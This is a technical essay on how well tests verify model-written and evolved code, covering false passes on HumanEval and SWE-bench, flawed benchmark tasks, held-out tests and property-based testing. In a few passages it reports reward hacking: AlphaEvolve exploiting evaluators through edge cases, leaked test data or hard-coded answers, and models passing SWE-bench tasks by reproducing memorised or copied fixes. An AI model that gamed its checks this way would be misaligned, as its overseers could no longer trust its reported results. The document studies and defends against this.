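| Model | Passed HumanEval | Passed HumanEval+ | False share of the passes | Share of wrong solutions that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 20 of 145 (14%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 16 of 120 (13%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
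| CodeGen-16B | 54 (32.9%) | 44 (26.8%) | 10 of 54 (19%) | 10 of 120 (8%) |

The last column is the quantity f from the formula for passing programs, if we treat HumanEval+ as the truth. It is much higher for GPT-4 than for CodeGen, a weaker model. CodeGen's wrong solutions usually failed even the original tests, while about half of GPT-4's passed them. A test suite that was good enough for one generation of models may be too weak for the next, because better models make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to detect.

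Liu and colleagues report that pass rates fell by "up to 28.9%". This is a percentage of the original pass rate, not percentage points, and it comes from a score that counts a task as solved if any of 100 solutions passes. With one solution per task, the largest relative fall among the 26 models was 23.1%.

The models' ranking changed too. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored below ChatGPT on HumanEval (71.3% against 73.2%) but above it on HumanEval+ (67.1% against 63.4%). WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which had tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval, also moved ahead, by only two tasks.

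One of ChatGPT's wrong solutions was for a task that asks for the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. In outline:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))     # the second set loses the order
```

The first line already produces the right answer, but the second turns it back into a set, and sets don't keep their elements in order. The usual version of Python stores a small set in a table with eight slots and, unless two numbers collide, puts each whole number in the slot given by its remainder after division by 8. HumanEval's inputs include [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], whose common elements 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and happen to come out sorted. EvalPlus added a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of the other two, so the function returns [8, 1, 6]. A reader couldn't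 tell from the task that 8 matters, or from the definition of the Fibonacci sequence that 93 does.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues picked a small suite with the same branch coverage as the full one. It averaged 11.3 tests per problem, and 86.0% of GPT-4's solutions passed it. A suite picked to catch other models' wrong solutions averaged 13.8 tests, and 78.7% of GPT-4's solutions passed it, close to the 76.2% that passed the full suite.

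EvalPlus is less suited to finding errors on large inputs. With 30 seeds and 1,000 mutations, an input is on average only three or four changes away from its seed, and each change to a number adds or subtracts 1. For `fib_int64`, EvalPlus would probably reach n = 93 only if ChatGPT had proposed a number close to it.

### Patches to real projects

The GPT-4 and ChatGPT scores above are from 2023, and HumanEval's short functions are unlike most programming work. SWE-bench, which largely replaced it, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a reported issue, and has to write a patch (a set of code changes) that resolves the issue. The patch passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed and doesn't break others that already succeeded. The model doesn't see these tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Many studies use SWE-bench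 Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after professional developers screened out vague descriptions and unfair tests.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined 877 passing patches from three systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so Wang and colleagues first ran the other existing test files too. This showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. One of them changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and the existing decoding function could no longer decode it.

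They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass on the developers' patch and fail on the generated one, or the reverse. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, so they checked 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify the correct behaviour. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers had written.

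From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the systems' scores by just over six percentage points. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. Counting all of them as wrong would raise it to about 31%.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also generated tests with a language model and compared patches with the developers' own. They found 26 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. In one of the Lite tasks, a function in the plotting library seaborn fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and should handle missing data. The original test only covers data in which both x and y have gaps. IBM's system wrote a patch that removes the gaps from each list separately and then raises an error if the lists differ in length, so it fails when only x has a gap.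 Worse, if x is 1, missing, 3 and y is 2, 4, missing, both lists shrink to two numbers, and the printed code would probably pair 3 with 4, which come from different data points.

Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench's evaluator, which reads each test's outcome from a text log, made errors when a test's entry ran over two lines. Fixing this changed the recorded tests for 54% of the tasks in Verified and revealed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passes. Together with the new tests, the fix changed 11 of the 45 places on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite. Amazon's system, which had led Verified alone, was now tied for first with devlo.

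A larger re-test followed in *SWE-ABS* (2026), with more effect on the rankings. Four of the top five systems changed places, and TRAE, which had led with a score of 78.8%, fell to fifth. The results of the three studies are not directly comparable:

| Re-test on SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches | Wrong or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate after manual checks | 877 | 11.0% |
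| Yu and colleagues, new tests on 26 weakly tested tasks | 584 | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS*, strengthened tests | 11,041 | 19.8% |

Yu and colleagues' 15.7% applies only to tasks already known to have weak tests, so the same method would give a lower rate over all tasks. The 19.8% covers far more patches, but it depends on the new tests being right, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. An older manual study of 251 patches from a single GPT-4 system, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 12.75% were wrong and still passed. A reasonable estimate for the systems of 2024 is that about one in ten passing patches is wrong, though the rate could be considerably higher.

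### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a much higher figure. For its paper *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

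That half is adjusted for how strict the reviewers were. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which still left them about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average.

However, a patch that reviewers would not merge can still be correct on every valid input. Reviewers could reject a patch because it did not solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because of its quality, for example if it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons concern behaviour, so one half is an upper limit on the false passes that these reviewers noticed.

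The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. METR does not claim that the models could not meet the reviewers' standards, since each had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch.

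### Tests that reject correct code

Benchmarks make the opposite error too. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and published an audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

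| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails. A task from the algebra library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

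OpenAI writes in its summary that all 82 tasks have tests that reject correct code, but in its detailed findings it describes flaws in the tests, the description or both. The 59.4% also can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model often failed. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark would be 16%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. METR's reviewers looked at a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR did not pick those patches at random either.

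The same selection explains why OpenAI's list has no entry for tests that are too weak. If a task's tests accept wrong patches, a model will tend to pass it, so the task is unlikely to be among those o3 kept failing. The audit therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the false-pass rates in the re-tests.

Overly strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that the parameter was part of a later Django release.

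OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decision after AI agents had assessed them, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the 731). In another, five human engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

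In this audit, the engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The other categories were overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted requirements, and misleading descriptions. Even the higher figure may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The figures also count tasks rather than patches, and a task with weak tests produces a false pass only when a model submits a wrong patch that the tests accept. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

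The two kinds of error can hide each other in a score. As before, c is the share of patches that are correct and f the share of wrong ones that pass. If the tests also reject a share r of the correct patches, the reported pass rate is

c(1 − r) + (1 − c)f

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of patches are correct, and that the tests reject 15% of the correct patches and accept 22.5% of the wrong ones. The pass rate is then 0.51 + 0.09 = 0.60, which equals the share of correct patches, even though 15% of the passing patches (0.09 / 0.60) are wrong.

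Adding tests lowers f but can raise r. Before the final SWE-ABS evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where the new tests required something specific to the developers' own patch, and corrected or removed those tests. Without such an inspection, a re-test would have counted some correct patches as false passes. The 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not judge pose a similar problem, because a test for any of them would require a decision that the issue leaves open.

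### What kinds of mistakes they are

Two of the studies sort the faults they found, though neither has a separate category for large inputs or numeric types. Wang and colleagues divided their 22 wrong patches by how each went wrong:

| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Solves the issue but breaks something that worked | 11 |
| Solves the issue for some valid inputs only | 6 |
| Adds an unrelated, harmful change | 3 |
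| Contains a plain coding error | 2 |

In an example from the first row, SymPy wrongly rejected an ordinary point as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was switched off. The patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. GenProg's patches for libtiff had similarly removed an inconvenient check. In the second row, a setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn should accept any fraction between 0 and 1, but the patched code still raised an error for some. The coding errors were in branches that no test ran, such as one that tried to catch a type of error the program had never defined.

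The other classification concerns code written by people. Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and found faults in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list or empty text, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size. One of the ten checks whether a date is valid with this condition:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
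    return False
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests revealed this error.

Edge cases are therefore a minority in both lists. The Fibonacci functions fail at the limits of a number type, whereas half of the wrong patches solved the issue but broke something else that had worked. Testing the repaired function at its boundaries might not find such a fault. Overflow would be rare in these benchmarks because Python's integers don't overflow, so we can't infer from these results how often it occurs in model-written C or Java.

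### From benchmarks to code in use

The re-tests show that a patch that passes a well-maintained project's tests still has a substantial chance of being wrong, but they do not give an error rate that applies to other code. Wrong patches cluster on certain tasks and projects. Of the 92 that Yu and colleagues' new tests exposed in Verified, 76 came from Django and SymPy. Many more wrong patches could pass in a project with few tests, while a developer who reads each patch and asks for changes could catch errors that the tests miss.

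The wording of a request also matters, and people at work rarely phrase requests the way benchmarks do. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) ran five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 versions of the instructions. When they told GPT-4o-mini to act as an expert, stressed that the task was important and required the answer in JSON, its pass rate fell by 12.2 percentage points more than the separate effects of the three instructions would predict. The GPT-4.1 models did not show this pattern, and o3-mini did better when it had to use a fixed format.

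How often a fault produces a wrong answer depends on the program's inputs. ChatGPT's `common` function always returns the right answer for days of the week numbered 1 to 7, because Python's hash table keeps those numbers in order. It would often return five-digit customer numbers in the wrong order.

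## What do held-out tests catch, and what do they miss?

Held-out tests are tests that aren't used to write or select a program. A program that does much worse on them than on the tests used to select it has overfitted. Passing them all is evidence that the program is correct, and if the test inputs are random, the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

### How much a run of passes shows

Suppose a program is wrong on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random, each independently of the others. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance of passing 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, just under 5%. So if 300 tests pass, either the failure rate is below about 1% or the tester has been lucky in a way that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound for any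 n comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests, all passed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A program that passes 300 tests doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of a failure rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on the share of good programs among the candidates, like the share c in the formula for passing programs. The bound also shrinks slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester needs about three million passes.

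The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. `fib_int64` is wrong from n = 93 onward, but it passes 300 tests on random whole numbers from 0 to 90, and it would pass a million. The bound is correct for that range, where the failure rate is zero. But the function fails on 908 of the 1,001 whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, or 91%. One random test from the wider range would probably expose the error, and two would do so more than 99% of the time.

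More tests from the old range therefore can't replace a wider range, but a wider range can leave small inputs untested. If a tester draws evenly from 0 to 9,999, nearly all the inputs are large, and 300 tests have only a 3% chance of including n = 0, where one of the model-written functions in Kang and Yoo's paper crashes. The tester can instead pick the number of digits first, from one to four, and then a random number of that length. Each test then has a 1 in 40 chance of being n = 0 and about an even chance of being 93 or more, so 300 tests will almost certainly include both. The 3/n bound now applies to this mixture of inputs, which may differ greatly from the mixture in actual use.

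### Evolving on one suite and judging on another

Researchers in automated program repair made this kind of comparison before LLM-driven search existed. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students submitted as homework. Each program had two independent test suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers built the other mainly with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs automatically, to cover every branch of the instructor's solution.

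Smith and colleagues used two tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, to repair the programs with the instructor's tests. TrpAutoRepair is the tool that Qi and colleagues' study calls RSRepair. They then ran the finished patches on the held-out KLEE suite. For both tools, the median patch passed all the tests it had been evolved on and 75% of the held-out ones. Patches made with only some of the instructor's tests did worse on the held-out suite. When the original program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair tended to break more held-out tests than it fixed. The students also overfitted, and neither tool differed significantly from them.

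Patches came out much worse when the suites swapped roles, with the KLEE tests guiding the repair. One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. In Python, and slightly shortened, one of GenProg's patches reads:

```python
def median(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or c < a < b:
        return a
    if b < a:
        return c              # right only if c is the median
    if b == c or a < b < c:
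        return b
    if a < c < b:
        return c
```

Only one of the six KLEE tests has b below a. Its inputs are 2, 0 and 1, where c happens to be the median. For 6, 2 and 8 the patch returns 8 instead of 6, and for 8, 6 and 2 it returns 2 instead of 6. The instructor's suite contains both inputs. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and the patch is wrong for two of them, so ten random tests, each using three different numbers, would all miss the fault less than 2% of the time.

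GenProg produced another patch for the same bug from the same tests with a different random seed. This patch returns c only when neither a nor b is the median, which is correct for any three numbers. (If two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median, so the patch's equality checks are correct, though Smith and colleagues call them incorrect.) Both patches pass every test in the KLEE suite, so only other tests could distinguish them.

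These programs have at most a few dozen lines, so the 75% may not hold for larger ones. With so few tests in each suite, some patches that passed both were probably also wrong.

Held-out tests can also show whether a remedy for overfitting works. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) took evolved programs that passed every test used in the search, across 24 introductory programming problems. They removed random pieces of each program and kept a removal only if the results on those tests stayed the same. After 10,000 attempts, most programs had shrunk to half their size or less, and the share that also passed the unseen tests had risen from 65% to 76%. Simplifying a program that had failed the unseen tests made it pass about a third of the time, while simplifying one that had passed made it fail about 1% of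 the time.

Smaller programs may do better because they have less room for code that suits only particular tests. However, Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches with and without a similar clean-up step and found that the step made no difference to overfitting. This may be because a GenProg patch is a small change to a program a student wrote, while Helmuth's programs had evolved from scratch and contained a lot of code that did nothing.

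Simplification can't repair `fib_int64`, because the fault is in the number type and no deletion would fix it. It can also do harm. None of the three tests for `average_b` uses an empty list, so a simplifier would delete the check for one, and the function would then crash on that input.

### Public and private scores in LLM-driven search

Pelleriti and colleagues made a similar comparison for LLM-evolved programs. Some of the 121 runs in their collection, EvoTrace, used problems from AtCoder, a competitive programming site. The search used a public score, and the researchers later re-scored the programs on AtCoder's private tests. The table shows the change in AtCoder rating points on the private tests from the seed program to the program with the best public score. EvoX, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve are evolutionary frameworks like OpenEvolve, and a dash means no usable private result. The problems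 with the largest gains or losses come first.

| Problem | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | EvoX | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | +2,194 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc046 | −1,995 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc026 | +1,735 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc024 | +1,606 | −1,610 | 0 | – |
| ahc027 | −69 | +30 | −45 | −489 |
| ahc008 | +37 | +38 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc039 | 0 | −32 | 0 | 0 |
| ahc025 | −16 | – | 0 | 0 |
| ahc016 | +2 | +7 | −1 | +5 |
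| ahc011 | – | – | −3 | – |

Each negative number is a case of overfitting, where the public score rose and the private score fell. On ahc024, both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve improved their public scores, but OpenEvolve's private score rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610. On ahc027, three of the four frameworks overfitted. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does, and recommend reporting a private re-score next to any public score.

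The paper also reports that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. This agrees with its table, where EvoX has three losses in ten results and OpenEvolve has three in nine. But the paper's summary counts only 30 results, while the table has 35. By the summary's figures, ShinkaEvolve would also be above 30%, with two losses in six.

The sample is too small to rank the frameworks, because one more loss or gain would change the order. Many of the changes are also tiny. Only three of the nine losses exceed 200 points, and the private score did not change in 16 of the 35 results. The large losses are still a serious warning, because users would have seen only a rising public score.

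### Checking against a slow program

Testing a program on new inputs requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is correct. Differential testing uses a second program as the oracle. EvalPlus uses reference solutions, and AIChilles uses the human-written program that the search started from.

The best reference is often a simple, slow program, because it is easier to get right, but it must be fast enough to reach the inputs where faults appear. At the speed Nayuki measured, OpenEvolve's recursive Fibonacci function would take over 22,000 years to compute F(93), and `fib_int64` gives the same answer on every input that function can finish. `fib_exact` needs only n additions to compute F(n), so it exposes the fault at once.

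A slow reference can also protect a search that relies on a faster evaluator. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. They wanted to prove that even finding a nearly optimal division is hard. Such proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one, piece by piece. The recipe for translating one piece is called a gadget, and a better gadget gives a stronger theorem.

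AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some connections weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. With it, the researchers showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of 0.987 of the best, where the previous limit was 0.9883. (For NP-hard problems, nobody expects an efficient exact method to exist.)

Checking a gadget is slow because 19 nodes can be put into four groups in 4¹⁹ ways, about 275 billion. AlphaEvolve therefore evolved the checking program as well and made it 10,000 times as fast, partly through branch and bound, which skips whole sets of cases once it has shown that none of them can matter. This made it possible to search through much larger gadgets. But the evolved checker was itself selected by a search, and a mistake in its logic for skipping cases could make it accept a bad gadget, so the researchers verified the final gadgets with the original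 brute-force program.

The slow check had to run only on the final gadgets, so its speed hardly mattered. It would catch a bad gadget that the fast checker had wrongly accepted, but it would never run on a good gadget that the fast checker had wrongly rejected. A wrong rejection could make the researchers miss a discovery, but it could not make their theorem false.

Differential testing misses a bug when both programs have it. For example, `fib_int64` and a Java version that uses `long` return the same negative number at n = 93, so the test passes. It also passes if both programs implement the same misreading of the specification, or if the new program is an edited copy of the old one and kept its fault. HumanEval's date checker rejects the 31st of every month, so if it were used as the reference, any program with the same error would pass and a correct one would be reported as wrong.

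Two programs are most useful as checks on each other when they work in different ways and come from different sources. Running the same search several times may not provide enough variety. Smith and colleagues ran GenProg 20 times on each bug and, where at least three runs produced a patch, combined the patches into one program that returned the most common answer. The combined programs were not significantly better than single patches. For TrpAutoRepair, combining patches this way helped only when the KLEE tests had guided the repairs, and the improvement was negligible.

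### Why a held-out set wears out

The 3/n bound applies to a single program chosen without looking at the held-out tests. Suppose instead that a user has 20 finalists, each wrong on 1% of inputs, and tries them on the same 300 tests until one passes. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

It is easy to correct for this if the candidates do not depend on the tests. For k candidates, the bound becomes

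p ≈ (3 + ln k)/n

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 20 candidates it is about 6/n, so 300 passes show a failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. Even with a million candidates it is only about 17/n. The same correction works when a search learns nothing from the held-out set except that each candidate so far has failed, because the next candidate is then the one it would have tried anyway.

The damage is much greater when the user or the model sees which tests failed. The next candidate can then handle those inputs, if necessary with a special case for each, and still be wrong everywhere else. No version of the formula covers this, because the program now depends on the tests. This can happen without the user cheating. When `fib_closed` fails a held-out test at n = 71, it is sensible to add that test to the evaluator, but the test is then no longer held out, and the next winner needs a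 new held-out test.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the system may exploit an evaluator through floating-point edge cases or leaked test data, and tells users to validate winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. It also suggests running each function twice on the same input to catch random behaviour, and keeping the scoring code in a file hidden from the model. It adds that a function that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer. Such a short runtime is a reasonable warning sign but not proof, since `fib_closed` would also finish in microseconds at n = 30 and contains no stored answers.

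A companion page, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, lists validation on separate data only for machine-learning pipelines and for tuning the software around AI agents, but it would make sense for other programs too. The page also recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. Partial credit can guide the search, but the final program should still pass every test, including the held-out ones.

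### Tests that change during the search

Google Cloud advises fixing random seeds so that every candidate gets the same inputs. This makes scores comparable and repeatable, but a program that passes once will keep passing, even if it is wrong on other inputs. Another option is to draw new random inputs for each evaluation, as Novikov and colleagues did when AlphaEvolve was rewriting FlashAttention.

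Suppose a program is wrong on 5% of inputs and an evaluator runs it on 20 random tests. The program has a 36% chance of passing them all. If the evaluator keeps using the same tests, a program that passes them once will pass them every time. If the evaluator draws 20 new tests in each of ten rounds and retests the old programs, the program has to pass 200 tests, and its chance of doing so is about 1 in 30,000.

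Fresh inputs make scores noisier, since one candidate may get an easier set than another. Giving all candidates in a round the same new inputs reduces this noise. Retesting the old programs takes extra computing time, and new inputs require an oracle to check the outputs, usually a reference program. Fresh inputs also don't widen the range being tested, so if the generator stops at n = 90, `fib_int64` will pass every round.

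Another possibility is to evolve the tests along with the programs. In *CoCoEvo*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a language model only a description of the task and the first line of the function, and the model writes both programs and tests. The system then alternates between improving one and improving the other. Since any of the tests may be wrong, it relies on agreement. A program's score is

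√(number of programs that pass exactly the same tests) × (number of tests they pass)

Four programs that all pass the same nine tests score √4 × 9 = 18 each, while a program that is the only one to pass its ten tests scores √1 × 10 = 10.

CoCoEvo scores each test on confidence and discrimination. Confidence is high if the best-scoring programs pass the test. Discrimination is highest if half of the programs pass, and zero if all or none do. The system keeps a test if no other test beats it on both measures, then drops those with below-average confidence. To generate new tests, CoCoEvo gives the model the current best program with its unexecuted lines marked. If every line has been executed, the model looks for boundary conditions that the existing tests miss.

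Li and colleagues tried this on 80 contest problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. They judged the final programs with LeetCode's own tests, about 644 per problem, which had played no part in the search. CodeT, an earlier method, also has the model write programs and tests and chooses by agreement, but does not evolve either. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Random choice of one program | CodeT | CoCoEvo |
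|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.25 | 46.25 | 49.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 44.00 | 47.50 | 55.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.00 | 41.25 | 45.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.00 | 72.50 | 76.25 |

With the Qwen model, evolving only the programs gave 51.75%, so evolving the tests as well added four percentage points. That is about three more of the 80 problems solved, and the gain could easily be partly luck.

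The effect of wrong tests is clearer. When Li and colleagues kept the tests that most programs failed, assuming that hard tests are good ones, Qwen's result fell to 37%, below the result of a random choice. A test with a wrong answer fails every correct program, so it looks very hard, and such tests dominated the selection. Wrong tests also hurt repair methods that relied on the model's tests. One of them, INTERVENOR, solved only 20.25% of the problems with Qwen.

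Agreement among programs protects against wrong tests only if the programs make different mistakes. Suppose three C programs overflow in the same way and pass nine tests, including one that wrongly expects the wrapped value at n = 93. Each scores √3 × 9, or about 15.6. A lone exact program that passes only the other eight tests scores 8, so it ranks below them.

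## What can property checks find that example tests cannot?

A property is a rule that a program's output should satisfy for every valid input, such as "the output list is in order" for a sorting function. Checking a property doesn't require a stored answer or a reference program, so a computer can test inputs that nobody chose in advance.

This method is called property-based testing. It goes back to QuickCheck, a Haskell tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000. Hypothesis is a widely used equivalent for Python. The tester writes a property and a generator, which describes the inputs to draw. The tool draws an input, runs the program and checks the property, and Hypothesis does this 100 times by default. If a check fails, the input is a counterexample, and the tool looks for a smaller one that still fails, a step called shrinking.

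OpenEvolve's introductory example, described earlier, scores a sorting function on two lists without repeated numbers. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a faulty sorting function that would pass both tests. It takes the first number in the list, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and drops any others equal to the first. The paper's property test draws random lists of whole numbers and requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. On a list such as [7, −2, 7, 30], the output has only one 7 and the test fails. Shrinking then removes items and reduces numbers, and would typically end at [0, 0].

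A property test for sorting needs to check both that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, point out that a sorting function that drops items can still return an ordered list. GenProg's repair, which always returned an empty list, passed its tests for the same reason.

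Fuzzing also runs a program on many generated inputs, but a fuzzer usually detects only crashes and similar failures. `fib_int64` returns wrong numbers without crashing, so an ordinary fuzzer would miss the bug. Naziri and colleagues compared the two approaches on the C compilers GCC and Clang. Two specialised fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes, and model-written property tests found 4 others. Across all the programs in the study, most bugs the property tests found were wrong results.

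Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs. For example, doubling every number in a list should double the average. `average_b`, which drops fractions, returns 1 for [1, 2] and 3 for [2, 4], so at least one answer is wrong. The tester can find this error without knowing that the average of [1, 2] should be 1.5.

### Four Fibonacci properties

Let f(n) be a program's answer for the nth Fibonacci number. If the program is correct, these four properties hold for every n ≥ 2:

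| Property | Formula | Example at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) | 55 = 34 + 21 |
| Order | f(n) ≥ f(n − 1) | 55 ≥ 34 |
| Cassini's identity | f(n) · f(n − 2) − f(n − 1)² = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ | 1,155 − 1,156 = −1 |
| Square | 5f(n)² + 4(−1)ⁿ is a perfect square | 15,129 = 123² |

In Hypothesis, a test of the recurrence looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

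@given(st.integers(min_value=2, max_value=1000))
def test_recurrence(n):
    a = int(fib_int64(n - 2))    # int() converts to unbounded integers
    b = int(fib_int64(n - 1))
    c = int(fib_int64(n))
    assert c == a + b
```

With the three calls to `int`, the test fails at n = 93, where `fib_int64` first returns a wrong number. Without them, NumPy also adds a and b in 64-bit arithmetic, so the check overflows in the same way as the function and the test passes for every n.

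An overflowed 64-bit result differs from the true value by a multiple of 2⁶⁴, which makes the two numbers equal modulo 2⁶⁴. Addition, subtraction and multiplication preserve this equality, and the recurrence and Cassini's identity use only these operations. Both therefore still hold modulo 2⁶⁴ for the wrong values. Checking them in 64-bit arithmetic can't reveal the overflow, because that arithmetic can't distinguish numbers that differ by a multiple of 2⁶⁴.

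At n = 93, for example, adding f(92) and f(91) in 64-bit arithmetic gives the same negative number that `fib_int64` returns, so the check passes. In unbounded integers the sum is the true F(93), and the check fails. The left side of Cassini's identity should be 1 here. In unbounded integers it is 1 − 2⁶⁴ · F(91), about −8.6 × 10³⁷, but 64-bit arithmetic drops the multiple of 2⁶⁴ and leaves 1.

The table shows where each check on `fib_int64` fails:

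| Check | First failure in 64-bit arithmetic | First failure in unbounded integers | Failures from n = 93 to 108, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | never | 93 | 4 of 16 |
| Order | 93 | 93 | 8 of 16 |
| Cassini's identity | never | 93 | 16 of 16 |
| Square | 46 (false alarm) | 93 | 16 of 16 |

The order check works in 64-bit arithmetic because comparing two numbers cannot overflow. If the tester writes it as f(n) − f(n − 1) ≥ 0, however, the subtraction can overflow, and the first failure moves to n = 95. The square check, by contrast, rejects the correct value of f(46) because 5f(46)² is too large for a signed 64-bit integer.

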